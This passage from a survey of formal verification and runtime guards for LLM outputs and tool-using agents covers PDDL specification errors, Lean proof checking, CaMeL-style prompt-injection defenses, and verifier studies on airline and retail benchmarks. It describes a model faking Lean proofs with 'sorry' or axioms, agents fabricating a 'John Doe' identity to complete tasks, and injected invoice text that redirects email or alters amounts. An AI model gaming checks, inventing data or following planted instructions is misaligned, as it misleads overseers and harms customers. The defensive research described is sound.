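Now suppose the model interprets "leave the cabinet locked" as a description of the current state. It correctly lists the locked cabinet among the starting facts but writes only `(in-theatre morphine)` as the goal. The planner returns *unlock, take, go, deliver*. VAL accepts this plan because every action is possible and the goal holds at the end, even though the robot leaves the drug cabinet unlocked.

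This is a specification leak, and a better planner wouldn't prevent it. Locking the cabinet adds a step the written goal doesn't require, so a planner that always finds the shortest plan will leave it out.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls specification the bottleneck and cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations were correct. Those figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, July 2024) and describe two models from that year. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 24.8% without any special training, and Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after training on the benchmark's own examples. The survey gives most of its main findings the lowest certainty rating.

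*Planetarium* strictly tests whether a translation is correct. Its program turns the model's problem file and a reference file into graphs of objects and facts, adds any facts that the goal implies, and checks whether renaming the objects can make the graphs match. Of GPT-4o's translations, 94.4% described a problem with a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. In many of the errors, the models broke a convention by adding object types that the domain didn't use. Scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored types, so 24.8% understates how often GPT-4o's translations captured the intended problem.

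*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on about 60 problems from the same benchmark. Each model got one worked example and up to two chances to repair its translation.

| Model | Year of test | Solvable | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 94% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2026 | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 100% | 98% |
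| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 100% | 100% |

The comparison isn't exact because GPT-4o had no worked example or repairs and was tested on many more problems. Even so, 24.8% is out of date as a measure of what leading models can do on this benchmark.

Informal requests give similar results. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of a company that tests video games. More than half of the goals came from people with no experience of PDDL. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the given domain, and the correct response was to say so, but each model wrote a formal goal for two to four of these 45. The hospital robot would face the same problem if the nurse asked it to keep the morphine cool, because its domain has no facts about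 temperature.

Rosa and colleagues also tested problems with quantities and durations. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 produced problem files that passed all the automatic checks in 93% to 100% of cases, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference file exactly. A mismatch isn't always an error, since two different files can describe the same task, but some differences matter. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini was asked for a problem file in which a rover collects a soil sample and the planner must "minimize the recharge counter". The model's file left out the instruction to minimize recharges, so a planner using it would treat a plan with five recharges as no worse than a plan with none.

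One of the automatic checks used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to compare the file with the request, and it accepted the rover file. The researchers reviewed 24 of the model's decisions by hand and agreed with 13. The model had accepted three of the seven wrong translations and rejected eight of the seventeen correct ones. A stronger model might do better, but by the formula above, even a 5% error rate can be a problem when most proposals are wrong.

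### Checking proofs with Lean

Lean converts a finished proof into a single expression for its kernel, the small checking program from the first section. Each step must follow from definitions, axioms or theorems that the kernel has already checked. The model's explanations and the names of the theorems do not affect the check.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the largest example so far, a proof of that theorem. Anthropic's model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. According to a technical report from Anthropic, the final theorem depends on 29,511 proved theorems, all of which were rechecked. A reader can trust the result without reading the 13 million lines, but does have to check that the statement proved is the right one. That statement fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ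 for any n above 2.

Before relying on a Lean proof, a reader should also check for gaps and added assumptions. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof so they can work on other parts first. They can also declare an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. A model that can't prove a theorem could use either to make the file compile, so the guard has to search for both.

The definitions matter too. Suppose an airline wants a proof that refunds never make an account's balance negative, and a model writes the theorem as

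balance − refund ≥ 0,

where both are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean's natural numbers can't be negative, so it defines 300 − 500 as 0. The theorem is true for every possible refund, and the kernel will accept a correct proof of it. It doesn't stop the airline from refunding $500 from an account that holds $300.

Proofs about real systems rest on longer lists of assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation examined Lean proofs about SP1, a virtual machine that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. According to the developers' announcement, the proofs assume that Lean's kernel is correct, that the developers' tools accurately converted the design into Lean, and that the developers correctly translated the official description of the processor. They also assume that the machine's memory is consistent and that the mechanism for joining separately proved parts works.

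Models have become much better at finding proofs about programs. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested three coding agents on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems. For each problem, the agent must write a specification in Lean, prove it equivalent to a human-written reference, write the program and prove that the program meets the reference. No system in the original evaluation completed all four tasks for more than one problem, but the new agents did so for up to 59. The best agent wrote and verified a program for 96% of the problems whose human-written parts were sound. Many of the reference specifications were wrong, and this was the main obstacle to a higher score.

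### Bugs in verified software

Verified software can still contain errors even when its proofs are correct. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three systems for coordinating several computers, each with machine-checked proofs of its central protocols. By reading the code and testing it, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. They found none in the verified protocols. Most of the bugs were in the ordinary code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. The rest were in the specifications and the verification tools, one of which reported success if the program searching for the proof crashed.

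Compilers, which turn source code into instructions for a processor, show a similar pattern. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves like the source code, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers by compiling random C programs with several of them and comparing the results. Over three years they found more than 325 bugs across the compilers. The early bugs in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover, and one arose because the formal description of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. After the developers fixed these, tests using about six years of processor time found no further cases of CompCert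 producing wrong code.

Verification had therefore removed a large class of errors, but only from the parts it covered. Such proofs also used to take a lot of work. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library random inputs and check for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that software converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input could cause a crash. The proofs run to about 180 million lines in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean.

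A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since there are about 10²⁴¹ different inputs of just 100 bytes. The proofs cover every input up to a fixed size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits:

- The proofs cover 239 test programs, so they don't apply to functions that these programs never call.
- Each input must be smaller than 64 MB.
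- The proofs assume a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Most laptops and servers use other processors.
- The property is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library that decodes an image into the wrong picture can still satisfy it.

Within these limits, the guarantee is strong. The proofs concern the compiled instructions, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them as it could a proof about the source code. According to OpenNET, the proof attempts also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat. Even a failed proof attempt can be useful, because it often points to an input that breaks the program.

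"Never crash" is an unusually convenient specification because it is the same for every library and the developers had already written the tests. People have to write a separate specification of what each program should compute, and they often get it wrong.

### Checking the specification

Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in the human-written specifications for 80 of the 161 problems in the CLEVER benchmark. They sent every finding to the benchmark's creators, who accepted them all. A checker that relied on these specifications would reject some correct programs and accept some wrong ones.

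Suppose a user asks for a program that returns the lowest fare in a list. A correct specification requires that the result is in the list and that no fare in the list is lower. The table shows four ways to get the specification wrong.

| Faulty specification | Consequence | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| No fare is lower than the result | A program that always returns 0 passes | Examples of wrong results, or mutations |
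| The result is in the list and lower than every fare in the list | No program can pass | Examples of right results, or a vacuity check |
| If the list is empty and contains a fare, the result is the lowest fare | Every program passes | A vacuity check |
| The result is the lowest fare before baggage fees, but the user wanted the total price | The program picks the wrong flight | Back-translation or independent review |

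**Tests against examples** compare the specification with results that people have worked out by hand. For the fares 340, 290 and 410, the specification should accept 290 and reject 340 and 0. The two wrong results check whether it accepts too much. Developers often include only right results, which can't reveal this problem.

A tool can test a specification with **deliberate mutations**, which are small changes to a correct program, such as replacing "lowest" with "highest" or subtracting 1 from the result. If a changed program gives wrong answers but still meets the specification, the specification is too weak. A tool can also delete one condition at a time from the specification. If every wrong program still fails the remaining conditions, the deleted condition may be redundant, or the set of wrong programs may be too small. Mutations can't reveal a misunderstanding that the original program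 and the specification share.

**Vacuity checks** look for specifications that are trivially true or false. One check searches for an input that meets all the assumptions. If none exists, every program satisfies the specification, so a proof shows nothing about the program. Another confirms that each permitted input has at least one acceptable result. CLEVER's scoring lacked this second check. It required a proof that the model's specification was equivalent to the reference, and two specifications that no program can meet are always equivalent.

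**Back-translation** turns the formal text into ordinary language so that the person who made the request can compare the translation with what they asked for. The translator shouldn't see the original request, because it might repeat the request instead of describing what the formal text requires. For the hospital robot, the result would be "The morphine must end up in the operating theatre", and the nurse might notice that it doesn't mention the cabinet. Rosa and colleagues consider such explanations especially valuable when a request is incomplete or ambiguous, but leave them to future work. The method fails if the translation omits or obscures a detail, or if the user doesn't read it carefully.

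In **independent review**, a second person or system reads the specification or writes another from the same request. A prover can then try to show that the two specifications are equivalent. If it finds a case where they differ, at least one is wrong or the request is ambiguous. Comparing them finds errors that no one thought to test for, but also produces false alarms. On the 80 CLEVER problems with sound references, Claude's first two runs produced a valid specification for 77, but it could prove equivalence for only 61. Most of the others reflected a different, defensible reading of the description. Someone then has to ask the user which reading is right.

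Review can find far more errors than automatic testing. Sosso and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested CLEVER's specifications with generated examples and flagged 18 of them, whereas the agents and the benchmark's creators agreed that 80 had errors. The agents found many of these errors when trying to prove two specifications equivalent led them to a counterexample.

The reviewer's errors need to differ from the writer's. If the same model writes the specification, the program and the tests, a single misreading of the request can appear in all three, and every check will pass. A different model helps, but it may have learned the same habits from similar training data. Bhat and colleagues have people review the formal specification and use Lean to check the proofs that the checkers' code matches it. The reviewer then has much less to read, but can still easily miss an omission such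 as the unlocked cabinet without going through the original request line by line.

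## Enforcing rules on agents that use tools

The checkers in the previous section examine a finished text before anyone relies on it. An agent that uses tools acts one call at a time, and its next step often depends on what the last call returned. Its guard has to decide whether to allow each call before it runs, while the outcome of the task is still unknown.

### A check at the tool call

A program between the model and the tools can intercept each tool call, such as `cancel_reservation` with a booking number. It can read the tool's name and arguments, the earlier calls and their results, and the database that the tools use. It can then run the call, reject it and give the model a reason, or hold it until a person approves it. *POLAR* (2026) describes a check that searches for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed change, and rejects the change if it finds none.

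Such checks matter most when the tools don't enforce the rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* studied an airline agent on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The airline forbids cancelling certain tickets, but its cancellation tool cancels any booking that exists. Of the agent's observed failures, 78% left the database in a wrong state without any error message. In one task, the customer tells a false story to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents handled this task correctly in at most 1 of 16 runs without a check, and in all 16 with a check that read the booking record, because the story had no effect on the record.

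A tool can also enforce a rule itself. In the retail part of the benchmark, the tools already reject many forbidden calls, and extra checks brought no benefit. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because a bug in the checks blocked corrected retries. Developers who control the tools may do better to put the rules in them. Those who add a separate check also have to decide what happens when it crashes. In this study the call then went through, which avoids false alarms but leaves that call unchecked.

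### Languages for writing rules

Developers can write each check as an ordinary program, but a long list of rules is easier to review in a language made for the purpose. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) proposes one in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A transfer of $100 to the user's son Bob goes through, but a transfer to a new colleague called Bob needs the user's confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or make the model reconsider.

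Whether a rule should require the user's confirmation or block the tool call depends on who the user is. It makes sense to ask the owner of a bank account to confirm a transfer. But an airline customer who wants a refund to the wrong card will confirm that too, so the airline's rule should block the call.

AgentSpec rules are easy to read, but their conditions call functions that someone has to write. One rule stops a household robot from pouring water on things that must stay dry, and it relies on a list of objects that may get wet. If the list included a laptop by mistake, the rule would let the robot pour water on it, a missed failure, and if the list left out a houseplant, the rule would stop the robot from watering it, a false alarm. With rules for ten kinds of household hazard, the robot agent carried out none of the hazardous test tasks, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell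 from 58.6% to 54.3%.

Many business rules concern the order of calls and the values passed between them. Agent-C, the guard from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, enforces both kinds. One rule lets the agent open an order only if the order exists and belongs to the customer identified by an earlier lookup. Another allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its instructions but still attempted a refund to a PayPal account when a simulated customer insisted. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person. When Agent-C rejects a call, it makes the model generate another. If no call complies within a set number of attempts, the system issues a harmless error call instead of running a forbidden one.

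*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) measured how often agents broke rules whose conditions only a language model can judge, using tasks designed to provoke violations. An agent without the policy made forbidden calls in over 98% of these tasks. Putting the policy in its instructions reduced the rate to 13–15%, and a guard model trained for the purpose reduced it to about 8%.

### Fixing the program before the agent reads untrusted data

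In a *prompt injection*, an attacker tries to take over an agent by putting text in an email or web page, such as an instruction to forward the whole mailbox. Permissions that allow or block whole tools give little protection against this. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent allowed to send email can also email confidential data to an attacker.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, settles the steps of a task before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its three parts:

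- A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program.
- A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, but it cannot call tools.
- An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and calls the tools. It tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.

Suppose an employee writes, "Summarize the latest invoice from Acme and email the summary to Dana." The planning model could produce this program:

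```
invoice = find_latest_file("Acme invoice")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize this invoice", invoice)
address = look_up_contact("Dana")
send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

As the program runs, the interpreter attaches these tags:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `invoice` | Acme's file | The employee and Dana |
| `summary` | The request and Acme's file | The employee and Dana |
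| `address` | The request and the employee's contacts | The employee |

The company's rule for `send_email` requires that the address come from the user or the user's contacts and that the recipient be allowed to read the body. Both conditions hold, so the email goes out.

If the invoice contains hidden text with an instruction to send every invoice to an outside address, the quarantined model may follow it, but that model can only write text into `summary`. The program still has the same four steps, and the address still comes from the employee's contacts.

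The tags matter when the request itself relies on untrusted data. If the employee asks to send the summary to the contact named in the invoice, the program has to take the address from the invoice, so anyone who can alter the invoice can choose the recipient without changing the program's steps. But the tag on `address` now lists Acme's file as a source, so the interpreter rejects the call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as a typical attack that CaMeL blocks this way.

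*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a general form of the guarantee, which is that in programs with such labels, changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value labeled as trusted. In the example, the email goes to Dana's address whatever the original invoice contains. Like the earlier rule about health information, this requirement is defined by comparing several runs. The labels enforce it more strictly than necessary, because they mark everything derived from the invoice as untrusted, even when it is harmless.

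The guarantee doesn't cover the summary's content. If hidden text changes the amount due from $900 to $9,000, the email still passes every check, and Dana may pay the wrong amount. The quarantined model could also make that mistake without an attacker. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Sapien* that code cannot check whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. Their system can ask a language model to check, but only as a best effort.

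A fixed program also can't handle a request such as "complete the items on my to-do list", because the steps depend on the list. Sapien, developed at Google, therefore fixes a policy and lets the agent choose its own steps within it. A language model writes the policy from the user's request and the tool documentation. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", the policy requires the agent to list the transactions first. It then allows a payment only if the recipient sent money last week and the amount appears in that week's transactions. For the to-do list, the policy contains a gap that the system fills after fetching the list.

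To test these policies, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent, then checked whether the policy still allowed the attack. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo, a collection of prompt-injection tests, and 62% to 85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. The agents' task success rate stayed within a few percent of the rate without restrictions. An attack that only persuades the agent to stop working still succeeds, because it involves no forbidden call.

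Some companies may want to give agents less freedom than this. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a staff member cryptographically signs the permitted steps in advance. The system releases them one at a time, and a tool call runs only if its arguments fit the current step. Even a fully compromised model cannot trigger anything outside the signed steps, but the design doesn't support agents that have to explore.

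### The Verifier Tax study

Preventing forbidden calls is useful only if the agent can still do its job. In March 2026, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, reported 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations that measured both. They used the 50 airline and 115 retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, attempted every task three times in each of three architectures:

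- In *Tool-Calling*, every call runs immediately.
- In *Triad*, the model makes a plan and proposes a call, and a verifier reviews the call for general correctness.
- *Triad-Safety* works the same way, but the verifier's instructions also contain the company's safety rules.

The verifier was the same language model with different instructions. The model could revise its proposal after a rejection, but after a third rejection in the same turn the system accepted the latest proposal anyway. Zabolotnii's rule that a failed check must block and never approve automatically would forbid this. But the forced acceptances explain little of the result, because they occurred in only 28 of the 1,980 conversations with a verifier.

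A task counts as a safe success if the final database is correct and the agent broke no rules. The agent must verify the customer's identity, get confirmation before irreversible changes and use no made-up data. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, followed by the percentage completed safely.

| Model and tasks | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 25.3 / 0.7 | 23.3 / 0.0 |
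| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 26.0 / 5.3 | 25.3 / 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 4.4 | 5.5 / 2.9 |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden calls, but the rate of safe success never rose above 5.3%. The "tax" in the title is the extra computing, as architectures with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes).

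The agents were weak even without checks. In the Tool-Calling column, safe success is between 0% and 2.6%, and every task that GPT-OSS-20B completed involved a violation. Adding a verifier didn't lower safe success in any row, and the largest change was an increase, from 1 to 8 of GLM-4-9B's 150 attempts at airline tasks. Giving GPT-OSS-20B more turns in retail conversations didn't help much, and success stopped improving at 30 turns when the researchers raised the limit in steps from 10 to 80.

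### Did blocked agents find other unsafe routes?

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* attributes the low safe success to agents finding other unsafe routes after the verifier blocked one. It also lists as one of the field's main claims that enforcement reduces safe success, and gives this claim its lowest certainty rating. The table contradicts the claim, and other data from the study make the survey's explanation doubtful.

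The unsafe route was to make up an identity. In one retail task, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task. But this example comes from the Tool-Calling architecture, which has no verifier, so no earlier rejection could have led the agent to make up the identity.

The same route was open in Triad-Safety from the start. The verifier had instructions to approve every identity search, since the agent needs these searches to find out who the customer is, but the instructions did not require the search terms to come from the customer. Made-up data was by far the most common violation in GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations, which also produced the 94% figure. That figure cannot include the made-up searches. If it did, the verifier would have stopped about 16 of them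 for each one that got through, far more rejections than the study recorded.

With a verifier, the rate of unsafe successes hardly changed for GPT-OSS-20B and fell from 28.0% to 20.7% on GLM-4-9B's airline tasks. It should have risen if blocking pushed agents towards unsafe routes. In the 28 conversations with three rejections in a row, the verifier gave the same reason each time, which suggests that the model was repeating itself. The simpler explanation is that two small models often broke the rules and that the verifier could not determine where an identifier came from. The study doesn't report what each agent tried after a rejection, so some may still have found a way around one.

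A conventional program can check where a value came from. Sah and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any identifier that does not appear in the results of earlier tool calls. The name and postcode in an identity search would instead have to come from the customer's own messages. CaMeL's tags record the source of each value.

### Stronger models and verified plans

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models and gave them more help after a rejection. In the Soteria system, the model writes a plan with a branch for each result a tool might return. Before the first call, a program verifier checks that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path obeys the rules. In one example, a plan looks up a booking and cancels it if it is less than 24 hours old. The verifier rejects it because the plan never checks whether the passenger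 has already flown part of the trip. The model then has up to eight attempts to repair the plan.

The model may depart from its plan, so a monitor also checks each tool call against the rules. When the monitor blocks a call, the model can use the remaining steps of the plan to find a permitted alternative.

| Source | Tasks | Model | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reason Less, Verify More* | τ²-bench, airline | GPT-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
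| *Reason Less, Verify More* | τ²-bench, airline | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* | τ-bench | GPT-5 | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* | τ-bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| He and colleagues | τ²-bench, airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| He and colleagues | τ²-bench, airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 88.0% |
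| He and colleagues | τ²-bench, retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| He and colleagues | Toolathlon (43 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6% | 18.6% |

In the figures from *Reason Less, Verify More*, a task is successful if the final database is correct. In the other figures, the agent must also have broken no rule. Comparisons between studies are rough because the rules and benchmark versions differ. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 52% of airline tasks safely without any checks, while the models in the Verifier Tax study completed less than 1% safely. Enforcement therefore does not inevitably lead to a low rate of safe success.

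Blocking alone can still reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. When He and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of AgentSpec rules for the retail tasks, safe success fell from 46.5% to 37.7%. Soteria's advantage comes from both its plans and its monitor. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini reached 50% with verified plans alone and 60% with the monitor added.

Soteria's agents committed no violations in any test, but this follows from the design because the researchers measured violations against the same rules that the monitor enforces. A language model drafted the rules, and people spent a few hours per benchmark checking them. The team also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. An airline would not have this advantage on its first day using the system.

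The extra planning raised the average cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80. On Toolathlon it lowered the cost from $0.97 to $0.43, because the agent needed only one plan per task and wasted fewer steps. But the model completed 18.6% of Toolathlon tasks under Soteria, compared with 30.2% without checks if violations don't count.

### From safe actions to safe tasks

Suppose a customer asks to move from a Friday flight to a Saturday one. The agent cancels the Friday booking, which the rules allow. It then tries to pay for the Saturday flight with a voucher that the rules exclude, so the guard rejects the call. Every call that ran was permitted, but the customer now has no flight. As with vehicles, a guard that checks only the next action can let the system reach a state with no safe fallback. Checking the whole plan before the cancellation can prevent this, but only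 if someone has written a rule against leaving the customer without a booking.

Information can also become outdated between calls, as happened with the passport application that changed after it was checked. In Zabolotnii's example, an agent makes only permitted calls but prepares a medication order from an old list of the patient's medicines. The remedy is again to tie each approval to a particular version of the data.

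Other tasks become unsafe when the agent leaves out a required action. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A guard that judges each tool call separately can block a write, but it can't make the agent read the file afterward. Soteria accepts a plan only if every successful path includes the read, and it checks for unfinished duties when the agent tries to end the task.

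The share of forbidden calls that a guard intercepts is a poor measure of safety. In the Verifier Tax study, a call that the verifier rejected three times counted as three interceptions even if the system then ran it. It is more informative to report how many tasks the agent completed safely, how many it completed with a violation and how many it didn't complete.

An agent that never acts commits no violations, so evaluations should also measure whether agents complete their tasks. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) gives each task two versions that differ in a single fact, such as whether a required approval exists. It measures how often the agent breaks the policy in the risky version, how often it completes that version safely, and how often it completes the harmless one. *AgentBoundary* (2026) also reports how often agents refuse work they are allowed to do.

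Each rule needs its own count of false alarms. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, the check on cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked a call. The check on baggage changes was wrong in 40 of 42 cases, each time blocking a correct change. The agent's overall success rate rose anyway, so that figure alone would not have revealed the faulty check.

Without checks, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 29.6% of its attempts but solved only 8.0% of the tasks in all five attempts. With checks, these figures rose to 42.0% and 26.0%. An airline that tested each task only once could easily mistake a lucky success for reliable performance.

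## Calculating the failure rate of a guarded system

Multiplying the learned part's failure rate by the guard's usually gives too low an estimate of the guarded system's failure rate, because, as described earlier, some scenes are hard for any perception system.

### Hard cases defeat both parts

Suppose a car's learned driver and its guard have separate cameras and separate detection software. Both miss pedestrians far more often in fog than in clear weather.

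| Scenes | Share of all scenes | Miss rate of each part | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 0.05% | 0.000025% |
| Fog | 1% | 5% | 0.25% |
| All | 100% | 0.1% | 0.0025% |

In clear weather and in fog, taken separately, the two parts' errors are independent, so the chance that both miss the same pedestrian is the square of either part's miss rate in that weather. Over all scenes, however, both miss the same pedestrian about 25 times in a million, while multiplying their overall miss rates gives only once in a million.

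Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two parts' chances of failing in a given scene, and p₁ and p₂ are their averages over all scenes, then

P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance is positive when the same scenes tend to be hard for both parts. In the example, it accounts for 24 of the 25 joint misses per million. Engineers rarely know its value because estimating it requires knowing how hard every scene is for each part.

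### Evidence from programs and language models

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested this assumption in the 1980s. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on the same million random inputs. Of the 27 versions, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight versions failed together.

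The students had made some of the same mistakes. For instance, more than one overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. This caused one program to fail on 37 inputs and another to fail on 231, including all 37. Knight and Leveson caution that they studied only one application.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. Of 69 attempts in three programming languages, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Having three programs vote on each answer still reduced the average number of failures from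 387 to 131.

Using different models helps only partly. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs by twelve models on 224 problems. On ordinary inputs, 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts, and on extreme inputs 72% did. Voting among three or five programs achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model.

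Language models that answer questions also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on a multiple-choice test with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

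It isn't clear whether better models will reduce this problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often on their wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models they studied had more distinctive patterns of failure. The two studies measured different things, since two programs can fail on the same input with different wrong results. The more worrying finding for a developer who uses one language model to check another is that a judge tends to accept wrong answers it would have given. Kim and colleagues observed that this made weaker models look more accurate than they were.

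### The Littlewood–Rushby bound

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by making a different kind of claim about the guard, that it may have no design faults at all. The idea grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Its main protection system ran about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might believe that it had no design faults.

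Applied to a guard, *perfect* means that it never misses a failure, however long it runs. Let P be the probability that the guard is not perfect, and F the rate at which the learned part fails dangerously. The bound follows in four steps:

1. A missed failure requires that the learned part fail and the guard not stop it.
2. A perfect guard stops every failure, so a missed failure also requires an imperfect guard. The probability of a missed failure is therefore at most P(learned part fails and guard is imperfect).
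3. By the rules of probability, this equals P(learned part fails, given that the guard is imperfect) × P(guard is imperfect).
4. Whether the guard is imperfect has no bearing on whether the learned part fails now, so the first factor is just the learned part's failure probability.

Over time, the rate of missed failures is therefore at most F × P.

Only the fourth step fails for two ordinary failure rates. If the guard misses a pedestrian in this scene, the scene is probably foggy, and the learned driver is more likely to miss the pedestrian too. But a flaw in the guard's code is there in every scene or in none, so it isn't evidence about the weather in this one. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, compare this to drawing a ball from each of two urns, where neither draw affects the other. One urn contains every situation the system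 could meet, and the other contains every guard that the development process could have produced.

The bound is conservative because the second step treats an imperfect guard as stopping no failures, whereas a real guard with one obscure flaw would still stop most of them.

The product is an average over two possibilities. With F = 10⁻⁴ per hour and P = 10⁻³, there is a 99.9% chance that the guard misses nothing and a 0.1% chance that it misses up to one failure every 10,000 hours. Cars with the same guard share any flaw in it, so a larger fleet doesn't average out this risk.

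Nobody knows F and P exactly, and doubts about one can raise doubts about the other. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the task well, which would give F = 10⁻⁵ and P = 10⁻⁴, or badly, which would give F = 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ and P = 1.9 × 10⁻³. The averages are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, and their product is 10⁻⁷. The average of the two products is 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, almost twice as high.

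Littlewood and Rushby describe one remedy, to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that F is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that P is below 10⁻³ can be at least 85% confident that F × P is below 10⁻⁷, regardless of how the two doubts are related.

### Adding the shared causes

The bound doesn't yet cover shared causes, such as the failure of a radar that both parts use. Littlewood and Rushby add a term M for the rate of such failures and leave them out of F:

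rate of missed failures ≤ M + F × P.

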